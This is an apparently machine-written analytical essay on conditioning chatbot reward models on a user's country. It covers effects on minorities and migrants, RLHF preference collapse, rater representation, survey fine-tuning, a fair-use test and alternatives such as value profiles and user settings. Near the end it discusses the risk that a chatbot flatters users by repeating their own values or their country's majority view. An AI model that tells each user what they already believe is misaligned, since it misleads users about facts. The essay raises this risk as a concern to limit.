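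Switching a model's answer from B to A changes its accuracy for a group by 2p − 1, where p is the fraction of the group that prefers A. Accuracy for a group therefore rises whenever more than half its members prefer A, the country's answer, even if the national share is much higher. If the pooled model had already picked A, conditioning on nationality would not change the answer, and both models would be equally inaccurate for a minority that prefers B.

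Minorities should gain more often than they lose from a nationality input if groups inside a country differ less from one another than the country differs from the rest of the world. Groups inside a country do differ less on average. F_ST for ethnic groups is about a sixth of the figure for countries, and no social characteristic in the European alignment study produced a gap as large as the one between Sweden and Bulgaria. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence from the World Values Survey (WVS) in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They compared the answers of groups that differed in only one characteristic, using a measure that is zero when two groups answer identically. The average difference was 0.478 for country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. Some groups had as few as 11 respondents, so part of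 each figure is due to chance.

The comparison did not include religion or ethnicity, and an average is weak evidence of how one particular minority fares. A country input might help a religious minority on most subjects but hurt it badly when the prompt is about marriage or worship.

#### Migrants

For migrants, the result also depends on whether the developer uses country of residence or nationality. In the earlier example of countries X and Y, 70% of people in X and 30% in Y prefer A. If people who move from Y to X keep the preferences typical of Y, a model that uses their country of residence predicts A and is right for 30% of them, while a model that uses their nationality predicts B and is right for 70%. If half of them have come to prefer A, both models are right for 50%. National survey averages cannot be used to tell which case is more realistic, because they combine migrants with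 other residents.

### How training can turn a majority into a single answer

The effect on users also depends on the final stage of training, when developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that this stage can nearly eliminate the answer a minority prefers, even if the reward model exactly represents the share of people who prefer it. They call this preference collapse.

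If training only maximised the average score, a 51% majority would be enough. A would score slightly higher than B, every B would cost a little reward, and the best strategy would be to answer A every time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this. When a fraction p of people prefer A, the ideal result of training is

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

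where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and β is the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to a 60/40 split.

| Starting model gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 14% | 20% | 87% |
| 50% of the time | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |

The trained model matches people's preferences only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often. A β below 1 weakens the penalty and exaggerates the majority's share. A β of 0.1 is realistic, since Jian and colleagues used it for one of their two preference-training methods.

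The starting model can also override the majority. In the first row, with β at 1, the trained model gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses to the same prompt and found that their starting models usually assigned one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Length may be one reason, because each added word generally makes a response less probable.

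In the imaginary country, where 66% of people prefer A, a β of 0.1 and an even starting model would produce B about once in 760 answers. A person who preferred B could ask many times without seeing it. In practice, developers often stop training before it reaches the formula's solution. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the bias but cannot eliminate it, because the solution itself is biased.

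However, preserving variety would satisfy fewer people overall. If the chatbot gave A 66% and B 34% of the time, a single answer would suit the minority group 44% of the time, up from 30% when it always gives A. But the figure would fall from 75% to 58% for the majority group, and from 66% to 55% for the whole country. A chatbot that knows nothing else about its users and gives each of them one answer satisfies the most people by always following the majority. Variety is more useful when people can ask again, or when the chatbot can present both options in one reply.

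#### Attempts to prevent collapse

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which in theory makes the trained model match the reward model's percentages. The simplest version often produced meaningless text, so they applied the term only to responses the starting model considered reasonably likely. In two small language models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29% and 41%. The restricted version offers less protection for answers the starting model rarely gives, which may include those of many minorities.

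*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the usual penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by that answer's probability, so that an answer receives less reward as it becomes more common.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of training methods, preference collapse disproportionately affects groups that are under-represented in the preference data. This should hold for groups that disagree with most raters, but a small group that agrees with them loses nothing. Adding a country input does not prevent collapse, because the model can still collapse to one answer per country, where a pooled model could collapse to one answer for the whole world. Similarly, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), methods designed for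 diverse preferences can still choose one acceptable answer and discard the others.

### Who is missing from the ratings

The reward model may also underestimate how many people disagree with the majority, because paid online raters may include too few of them. If the minority group makes up 20% of the imaginary country but only 5% of its raters, 73% of raters prefer A, compared with 66% of the population. The model still favors A, but it overestimates A's lead.

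When opinion is more evenly divided, underrepresenting a minority among the raters can reverse the result. Suppose 55% of the majority group and 20% of the minority group prefer A, and the minority makes up 20% of the country. Then 48% of the country prefers A, but if only 5% of the raters come from the minority, 53% of the ratings favour it. Training would exaggerate this error. If the starting model gave A half the time and β were 0.1, the trained chatbot would give A 79% of the time, compared with 31% if the raters had been representative.

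A small sample can miss a minority completely. With 12 randomly chosen raters, roughly the average for most countries in PRISM, there is a 7% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 20% of the population. The chance is 28% for a group of 10% and 54% for a group of 5%. Recruitment is also rarely random. PRISM's conversations were in English, which excluded people who speak only a regional language. However, raters should be compared with the chatbot's users rather than the whole population, and people with little internet access may be rare in both groups.

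How a developer combines ratings also affects minority users. If five people rate each comparison and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, a 66% preference for A becomes 78% in the training data. *Hidden Consensus* cites research by Prabhakaran and colleagues showing that majority voting can under-represent social groups and pass the bias on to models.

Adding minority raters may not be enough. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites evidence that models mispredict the preferences of minority raters even when they predict the majority's well. Raters can also choose only among the answers they are shown, and Zhang and colleagues, who created the Community Alignment dataset, found that language models' default answers vary much less than people's preferences. If all the answers shown express the same outlook, a rater with a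 different one can't record it by choosing among them.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Surveys reach more of the population than online rating does, but a model trained on survey data can still give less varied answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six language models on WVS answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They asked each model to answer as particular people, described by their country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and compared the answers with those of real respondents.

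| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the most common human answer | 39–42% | 48–58% | 50% |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.06–2.66 | 1.06–1.65 | 3.61 |
| Difference between people from different countries (0 to 100) | 18–31 | 4–10 | 38 |

After fine-tuning, the models' answers were closer to those of the people they were imitating. But five of the six models also chose the most common human answer more often than people do. All six used fewer of the available options than before.

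The most common answer is the best guess about a stranger, so choosing it is not always a mistake. The researchers recorded only each model's most probable answer, which hides any uncertainty in its predictions. But this cannot explain the change, because they did the same before fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned models often settled on an answer that wasn't the most common one. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of real respondents said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the models always answered "do not trust very much". *Aligned but Flattened* interprets this as a safe middle choice that is close to most people's answers. But the study's scoring gives partial credit for close answers, and under that rule an option chosen by more than half of people always scores best, so "trust somewhat" would have scored higher.

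The last row of the table, the study's main measure of diversity, compares imaginary people from different countries, so it does not directly measure variety within a country. A model could score well by giving every Nigerian one answer and every Australian another. The number of options a model uses per question is more informative here, because a model that uses about one can hardly vary its answers within any country.

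The researchers also examined the group of Nigerians that the models matched worst. The effect of fine-tuning on this match depended on the training data, although the researchers write that it made the match worse in every model family. With data from all 14 countries, the match improved for three models and worsened for three, in one case only slightly. When the data left out American and Australian respondents, it worsened for all six. Since the researchers picked this group for its low scores, it may not be typical of minorities.

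### Unequal accuracy between countries

Language models serve some populations better than others even before anyone trains them on national data. Jian and colleagues asked nine openly available models to predict how groups such as young women in Ethiopia answer 160 WVS questions, and compared the predictions with real answers from 59 countries. They call how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across countries "representational equality". Predictions were generally more accurate for countries that are richer, have more internet users and are better governed.

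The prompts named the country, but the models sometimes gave answers more typical of the United States. Over 95% of Iraqis and about 60% of Americans say they trust their family completely. One model, GLM-4-9B, predicted around 40% for both.

Correcting this kind of error can leave some people in the country worse off. When the WVS asked people to choose between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians chose security and 70% of Americans chose freedom. With an English prompt, the model Qwen2.5-72B predicted that Jordanians would always choose freedom. With an Arabic prompt, it gave security a probability of 79%. If a chatbot's advice changed in the same way, most Jordanians would benefit, but the 10% who put freedom first would get advice that suited them less often.

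Equality between countries can also be a misleading goal, because the most equal model can be less accurate even in the country where it does worst. GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy, at 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its accuracy varied more between countries than that of ChatGLM3-6B, the most equal model. The published gaps and ratios imply that the lowest accuracy in any country was about 0.66 for GLM-4-9B and about 0.62 for ChatGLM3-6B.

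In most of the versions that Jian and colleagues tested, training on preferences did not improve average accuracy, and equality between countries stayed about the same or got worse. Their results provide little evidence about minorities within countries, because they averaged the groups in each country, did not divide people by ethnicity or religion, and left out groups with ten or fewer respondents. They acknowledge that country averages hide differences within countries and cannot fully represent linguistic minorities.

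### Giving the model a group label

In the first version of the imaginary country, a model that knew each user's group could pick A for the majority and B for the minority, and be right for 74% of people. But a language model may represent a minority inaccurately. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models from 2023 on 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age and disability. They told each model to answer as someone with a given identity, then compared its answers with those of 3,200 people.

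On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Asked about being non-binary, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if everyone in the group had the same experience. Real participants' accounts were more complicated. One mentioned misconceptions about who counts as non-binary, and another used both he/him and they/them pronouns. Making the models' output more random did not solve the problem, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

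The models also described some groups as outsiders see them. Participants had written answers as themselves and as members of groups they did not belong to. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, the models' answers were often closer to the outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers. GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, linked its views on immigration to being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people rarely identify themselves in online text, and when a text does name a group, its author may well be an outsider.

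A country's name could have the same effect on a reward model, especially if foreigners write more about the country than its inhabitants do. The study did not test this. The models it tested are also old, although Wang and colleagues expect the problems to persist as long as developers train models to predict ordinary online text. A reward model trained on many ratings from members of a group would depend less on what outsiders have written about that group.

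### The fair-use test

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose a fair-use test for personalised models. Each group must do at least as well as it would with a generic model, and at least as well as it would by claiming to belong to another group.

Suriyakumar and colleagues' test is whether people would willingly provide the information. If either condition fails, members of the group would get better predictions by withholding it or giving a false answer. The test does not require equal accuracy, and they point out that a developer can make accuracy equal by giving worse predictions to groups that the model serves well.

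The researchers use an example of 101 imaginary people, divided into young and old men and women, to show how personalisation can hurt a group. The generic model makes 50 errors, none about young women. The personalised model, which adjusts separately for age and sex, makes only 24 errors, but all of them are about the 24 young women, because neither adjustment is right for people who are both young and female. A model that takes country as an input can fail in the same way if it applies one adjustment to everyone in a country.

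This also happens with real data. In four of six medical datasets, a common type of personalised model made significantly more errors for at least one group. In a separate study of patients with acute kidney injury, adding sex and race to a model that predicts deaths lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised the rate by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men who were neither Black nor white.

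#### Applying it within a country

The original test applies to the groups that the model receives as inputs. For a country-conditioned model, those groups are countries, and the imaginary country passes the first condition because the model's accuracy there rises from 34% to 66%. To protect minorities, a developer would also have to apply the test to groups within each country. The minority group fails the first condition because the model's accuracy for its members falls from 70% to 30%. It also fails the second if the model picks B for users in at least one other country, because members could get better answers by using software that makes them appear to be there.

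In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) asked models to judge the values of people in images. They found two kinds of error in the judgments of people who appeared Middle Eastern. Overall scores for each culture would have hidden these errors.

Testing small groups takes many people, however. Cornelis and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of 111 people per group for a gain of ten percentage points. To include that many people from a minority, a representative sample would need about 555 people if the minority is 20% of the population, and 2,220 if it is 5%. Recruiting extra people from the minority would reduce these totals, but only if the developer can identify its members.

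A developer who knows only a user's country cannot tell who belongs to the minority, so it is also harder to switch a harmed group back to the generic model when that group is within a country. The developer could let users turn off the country input. In the imaginary country, minority users who did so would get the pooled model's answer, which suits 70% of them.

### Losers under the pooled model

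A defender of country conditioning can reply that the pooled model picks the wrong answer for 66% of people in the imaginary country, including three quarters of the majority group. Under the first condition of the fair-use test, the pooled model is the baseline, and all that matters is whether conditioning makes anyone worse off. If the developer already used country conditioning and was considering removing it, the same reasoning would protect the majority group, whose accuracy would fall from 75% to 25%.

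The pooled model's choice also depends on which raters are in the pool. The minority does well only because raters in other countries share its preference for B. If the developer had recruited more raters from the imaginary country, the pooled model might have picked A, and the minority would have had 30% accuracy from the start. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting that no way of combining different preferences is neutral, though it acknowledges that Arrow's theorem doesn't formally apply to reward models.

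The result of the test also depends on which groups are chosen. Anyone who prefers B loses when the model switches to A, so if "people who prefer B" counted as a group, no change could pass unless everyone agreed with it. Developers therefore have to choose the groups in advance, for example by religion, region, language or migration history. The test then does not protect dissenters without a group label, who are most of the people who lose in the imaginary country.

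Another approach is to choose the model that is best for the worst-off group. In the first version of the example, the worst-off group is the majority under the pooled model, with 25% accuracy, and the minority under the country-conditioned model, with 30%. Country conditioning is slightly better by this standard, although it fails the fair-use test. A chatbot that gave each answer half the time would do better still, with 50% accuracy for both groups, but accuracy for the whole country would fall from 66% to 50%.

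Losses on one kind of prompt may also matter more than gains on another. Suppose conditioning on nationality changes the model's answers to ten prompts, and its accuracy for the minority rises by 20 points on eight of them and falls by 40 points on the other two. Average accuracy for the minority rises by eight points, which satisfies the first condition of the fair-use test. But if the eight prompts are about the tone of emails and the other two are about raising children in a minority religion, many members of the minority might still prefer the pooled model.

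## Alternatives to using country alone

A developer can add other group labels to a preference model, learn from each user's own choices, or ask users what they want. Each option has drawbacks and works badly for some people.

| Alternative to country alone | Main cost | Whom it probably serves worst |
|---|---|---|
| More group labels, such as religion and education | Sensitive questions, and raters from many small groups | People who are unlike others in their groups |
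| The user's past choices, or an interview | Time and privacy | New users |
| Country as a starting guess, revised by the user's choices | Some feedback from every user | Minority users, at first |
| The spread of preferences in a country | Many ratings of the same answers | People in countries with few raters |
| Preferences that users state themselves | A few settings or a long questionnaire | People whose stated values don't match their choices |

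### More group labels

Region, religion, education and class all predict some preferences, but their contributions don't simply add up. If five characteristics each explain 4% of the variance in a preference and are unrelated to one another, together they explain 20%. Real characteristics overlap, since people with more education also tend to have higher incomes. If k characteristics each have a correlation of r with the preference and ρ with one another, a linear model that uses all of them explains

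k r² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of the variance. With ρ = 0.3, the five characteristics explain only 9%. Even an unlimited number of similar ones could not explain more than 13%.

More labels also mean fewer raters in each group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used data from 971 raters, grouped by two genders, eight age bands, three racial groups and three levels of education. That makes 144 combinations with fewer than seven raters each on average, so the paper tested profiles with at most two characteristics. Dividing the raters by country as well would leave most combinations empty.

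In one study, 23 language models judged how polite, intimate or offensive short texts were. Without any demographic information, the models' judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Describing the rater tended to bring the judgments closer to those of majority groups but move them further from those of minority groups. The shift away from minority groups was worst for offensiveness, where adding a second characteristic increased it. The pattern appeared only in models trained to follow instructions.

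One of the texts was a Reddit comment criticising politicians who tell women what they can do with their bodies. When the prompt described the rater as a woman, a Llama model assigned an 84% probability to "not offensive at all". Two of the four women who rated the comment chose that answer, but one chose "very offensive". Four raters are too few to show what women in general think, but the example illustrates how a label can lead a model to underestimate disagreement within a group.

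In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, using the same kind of prediction layer as a reward model. When the same raters appeared in training and testing, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding an identification number for each rater improved them much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For raters the model had not seen in training, neither helped noticeably.

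Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the demographic details improved predictions most for raters whose combination of characteristics nobody else in the test shared. For common combinations, there was no consistent gain. The model had mostly used the details to identify individuals and had not learned much about how groups differ.

All the raters were American, so the study does not show that country is uninformative. It also left out religion and politics, which may predict more than age or gender. Language is a poor substitute for country, at least in prompts. When Wedgwood and colleagues translated World Values Survey (WVS) questions from English without naming a country, three of their four models gave answers slightly further from those of the language's speakers than they had in English.

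### Groups formed from people's answers

Researchers can also ignore labels and group people who give similar answers. Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2023) did this for 81 countries in *Endogenous Partitions*, using about 200 questions from the WVS and its European sister survey. They summarised each person's answers as a position on a few dimensions, then split each country into two groups so as to minimise disagreement within the groups, measured by squared distance.

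Splitting people by their answers, using two dimensions, reduced disagreement by an average of 41.5%. Splitting them by gender reduced it by 1.3%, and splitting them at the median level of education reduced it by 3.0%.

Much of this advantage is automatic, because the method forms the groups from the same answers used to score them. If people's positions on one dimension followed a normal distribution, with no distinct groups, splitting it in the middle would still reduce the variance within each half by 2/π, or 64%, compared with the 68% the study found for one dimension. With two dimensions, a normal distribution would produce a reduction of about 41% if the variance on the first dimension were nearly twice that on the second. The results therefore don't show that countries contain two distinct groups.

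The 41.5% is also a share of disagreement on the two dimensions only, and these leave out most of the variation in people's answers. In a combined sample from the United States, China and Zimbabwe, the first dimension captured 13% of the variation and the first ten captured 40%. If two dimensions captured 20% in a typical country, the split would account for only about 8% of all disagreement.

The same three-country sample provides some support for using country. Desmet and colleagues divided the respondents into three groups without using their nationality. One group contained 97% of the Chinese respondents, another 98% of the Zimbabweans and the third 80% of the Americans.

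Within countries, religion distinguished the groups better than other labels did. The percentage of people with no religious affiliation differed by an average of 21 points between a country's two groups, while the percentage of men differed by 8 points. But the issues that divided people varied by country. Americans divided mainly over religion and morality, and Nigerians over confidence in government and other institutions. A label that predicts preferences well in the United States might therefore predict little in Nigeria.

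A developer needs some of a new user's answers to assign the user to one of these groups, and could also use those answers to predict the user's preferences directly.

### Information from the individual

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of describing a person to a model. One language model used some of a rater's past ratings to write a value profile, a short description of the values that might explain those ratings. A second model then predicted the rater's other ratings from the value profile, demographic details, or the past ratings themselves.

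On the four largest datasets, past ratings gave the best predictions, and value profiles preserved more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. Demographic details generally added little, except in a survey of Americans' political opinions, where political affiliation helped a great deal.

One of the datasets, in which 160 people judged whether conversations were toxic, allows a comparison with country. Sorting these raters into two groups by value profile gave better predictions than sorting them by country. One profile described a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described strong reactions to negativity and potential harm. Country could still be more useful on other subjects, such as religion. The value profiles also had an advantage in this comparison because they drew on ratings that a new user would not have supplied.

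#### Survey answers

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tested similar information on 800 WVS respondents. They converted the answers to each question into statements and had a model predict which one the respondent would agree with. The table gives results for a version that combined similar answers.

| Information and method | Correct predictions |
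|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's other answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's other answers | 63.5% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

The last two methods use no language model. The final one finds people who gave many of the same answers as the respondent and predicts whatever most of them chose. It did almost nine points better than the worldwide majority, so the respondents' other answers contained a lot of useful information. GPT-4o did worse than the worldwide majority even when given 200 of those answers. When Jiang and colleagues trained a much smaller Llama model on other respondents' answers, it reached 73.6%. Collecting personal information may therefore achieve little unless a developer also trains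 the model to use it.

#### Interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. They then gave a language model each person's transcript and had it answer questions from the General Social Survey as that person.

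In the best-known result from the original 2024 study, simulated people matched participants' answers 85% as often as participants matched their own when they retook the survey, according to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Guessing the most common answer also scores highly on this measure. In the revised study, that guess was right 59.3% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. The guess therefore scored 75% without any information about the individual participant.

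A fairer measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% each kind of information closes:

| Information given to the model | Correct predictions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |

Survey answers alone were about as useful as a two-hour interview. Fine-tuning another model on other participants' data raised accuracy to 75.2% with interviews and surveys, but only to 62.2% with demographic details. However, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of participants' behavior in economic games with real money. It is unclear whether choosing between two chatbot answers is more like answering a survey or playing such a game.

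The two-hour interviews covered participants' childhoods, relationships and experiences of arrest. Few chatbot users would sit through one, and many would not want a company to store their answers. Value profiles are shorter but also sensitive, since they may reveal beliefs that a person has never stated. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people write or edit their own profiles, which would also let them correct wrong guesses.

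#### Learning from fewer choices

A model would need fewer choices from each user if it described every answer by a small set of qualities, such as formality and humour, and learned only how much the user cares about each one.

In *PrefPalette*, Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind with 19 qualities: nine features of style and the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory. To teach a small model to recognise humour, for example, they had a large one rewrite text with more or less humour, changing as little else as possible. They then trained a preference model to predict which comments would get more votes in 45 Reddit communities, weighting the 19 qualities differently for each community. Length had a lot of weight in a history forum, while empathy had more in support groups. The model's average accuracy was 46.6% higher than GPT-4o's, though GPT-4o had not been trained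 on the communities' votes.

PrefPalette modeled the preferences of communities, so its results don't show how well the method works for individuals. Members of a forum can disagree, just as people from the same country can. But people choose which forums to join, so membership may reveal more about their tastes than their country does.

### Country as a starting guess

Country is most useful when a developer has no other relevant information about a user. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model answer the WVS from written profiles of 480 respondents from 12 countries. Removing demographic details, including country, reduced accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54% when the profile covered the person's views on the topic, but from 57.4% to 54.8% when it left out that topic and covered the other 12 topics.

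A developer can therefore start with the country's average and revise it as the user makes choices:

estimate = (1 − w) × country average + w × average of the user's choices.

The best weight on the user's choices is

w = n t / (n t + s),

where n is the number of choices, t is the variance of personal tendencies within the country and s is the noise in one choice. Averaging n choices reduces the noise to s/n, so the formula compares how much people differ (t) with how unreliable the evidence about this person still is (s/n). This weight gives the smallest expected squared error.

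Suppose the variance of a single choice is 1, with 0.1 from differences between countries, 0.4 from personal tendencies (t) and 0.5 from noise (s). The table compares the expected squared error of this method with that of a similar method that starts from the world average.

| Choices by the user | Weight on the user's choices | Error starting from the country average | Error starting from the world average |
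|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.044 | 0.045 |

Knowing a user's country reduces the error by 20% before the user makes any choices, but by only 4% after five choices. Country is almost redundant by then, even though it still accounts for 10% of the variance.

Starting from the country average initially makes predictions worse for some minority users. Suppose positive scores mean a preference for blunt answers, the world average is 0, the country average is −0.3 and one user's true tendency is +0.6. After one choice, the model has a 62% chance of correctly estimating a positive score if it started from the country average and an 80% chance if it started from the world average. After five choices, the chances are 95% and 97%. The user is still slightly worse off than if the model had started from the world average,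 but much better off than if it always assumed the national preference.

The best weight is also higher when the country is more divided. The first choice would get a weight of 17% if t were 0.1 and 62% if t were 0.8. A developer should therefore move away from the national average faster on topics that divide a country's people.

The main difficulty is a lack of data. Many users never compare two answers. The formula also treats all n choices as reflecting the same tendency, but ten choices about tone reveal little about what someone wants to read about religion. The system could also prevent itself from learning a user's preferences if it shows only answers that suit the national average, because the user then can't choose anything else. Occasionally offering a different kind of answer would help, though people would sometimes see one they like less.

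### Predicting the spread of preferences

A chatbot could also respond differently when it knows that a country is divided. If 95% of people there prefer one answer, it can usually just give that answer. If the split is 55 to 45, it could present both options or ask what the user wants.

Ordinary reward models already predict the percentage of choices that favour each answer in a pair, but they can't distinguish indifference from firm disagreement. To tell the two apart, developers need the same people to rate similar answers more than once. The distinction matters because asking the user is useful only when people firmly disagree.

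Average ratings can hide differences in how much the members of each group disagree. Men and women who rated a Reddit comment about politicians gave it the same average offensiveness score, but all the men chose one of two categories near the middle of the scale, while the women's ratings ranged from one end to the other.

Sorensen and colleagues point out that modelling the spread of ratings directly requires many people to rate the same items and doesn't show which people disagree or why. With 12 raters per country, an estimate that 60% prefer an answer has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With 100 raters, it is still five points.

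Language models can't yet reliably estimate how much people's answers vary. In Wang's simulation of European survey respondents, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 60% of that of the real answers. A chatbot that relied on such estimates would overestimate how much people agree.

Training can improve the estimates. The AI model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* predicted the percentages choosing each answer with an average error of 0.0449, meaning that about 4.5% of people would have to change their answers for the prediction to be exact. The error was 0.0509 for a statistical model based on demographics and 0.0556 for the national figures. The questions came from surveys in the AI model's training data, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar subjects. The national figures were also only about one percentage point worse, so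 a more complicated model can help only a little.

### Letting users state their preferences

The simplest way to find out what users want may be to ask them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), 959 American adults completed a 57-item questionnaire in the style of the Human Values Scale. The researchers converted the ratings into scores on 19 values, relative to each person's own average.

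The 152 profiles used to test the method were chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Most people's priorities are less distinctive, so adapting a chatbot to a typical user would probably change its answers less.

General values may also be the wrong thing to ask about, since Yao and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers barely predict how they rank values in a specific situation. A setting that lets users choose between blunt and gentle answers is much quicker than a questionnaire and directly concerns the chatbot's behaviour. It also works for new users, and the company doesn't have to infer their beliefs.

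The main objection to using people's stated values is that a chatbot might use them to flatter people. In an example from Sorensen and colleagues, a model predicted how people would judge someone who chooses not to get a vaccine. It gave "moral" a probability of 92% for a person who strongly values individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% for one who puts the collective good first. These predictions may be accurate, but a chatbot that just repeated them would tell both users that they were right.

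Conditioning on country carries a similar risk, since it can reward a chatbot for repeating the majority opinion in the user's country. To limit this risk, developers could let preferences affect an answer's tone and the considerations it discusses first, but not its factual claims. The two users could then get different introductions to the vaccination debate but the same information about whether the vaccine works. Many users would probably want that limit, since truthfulness was the most common request when PRISM participants described how an AI system should behave.
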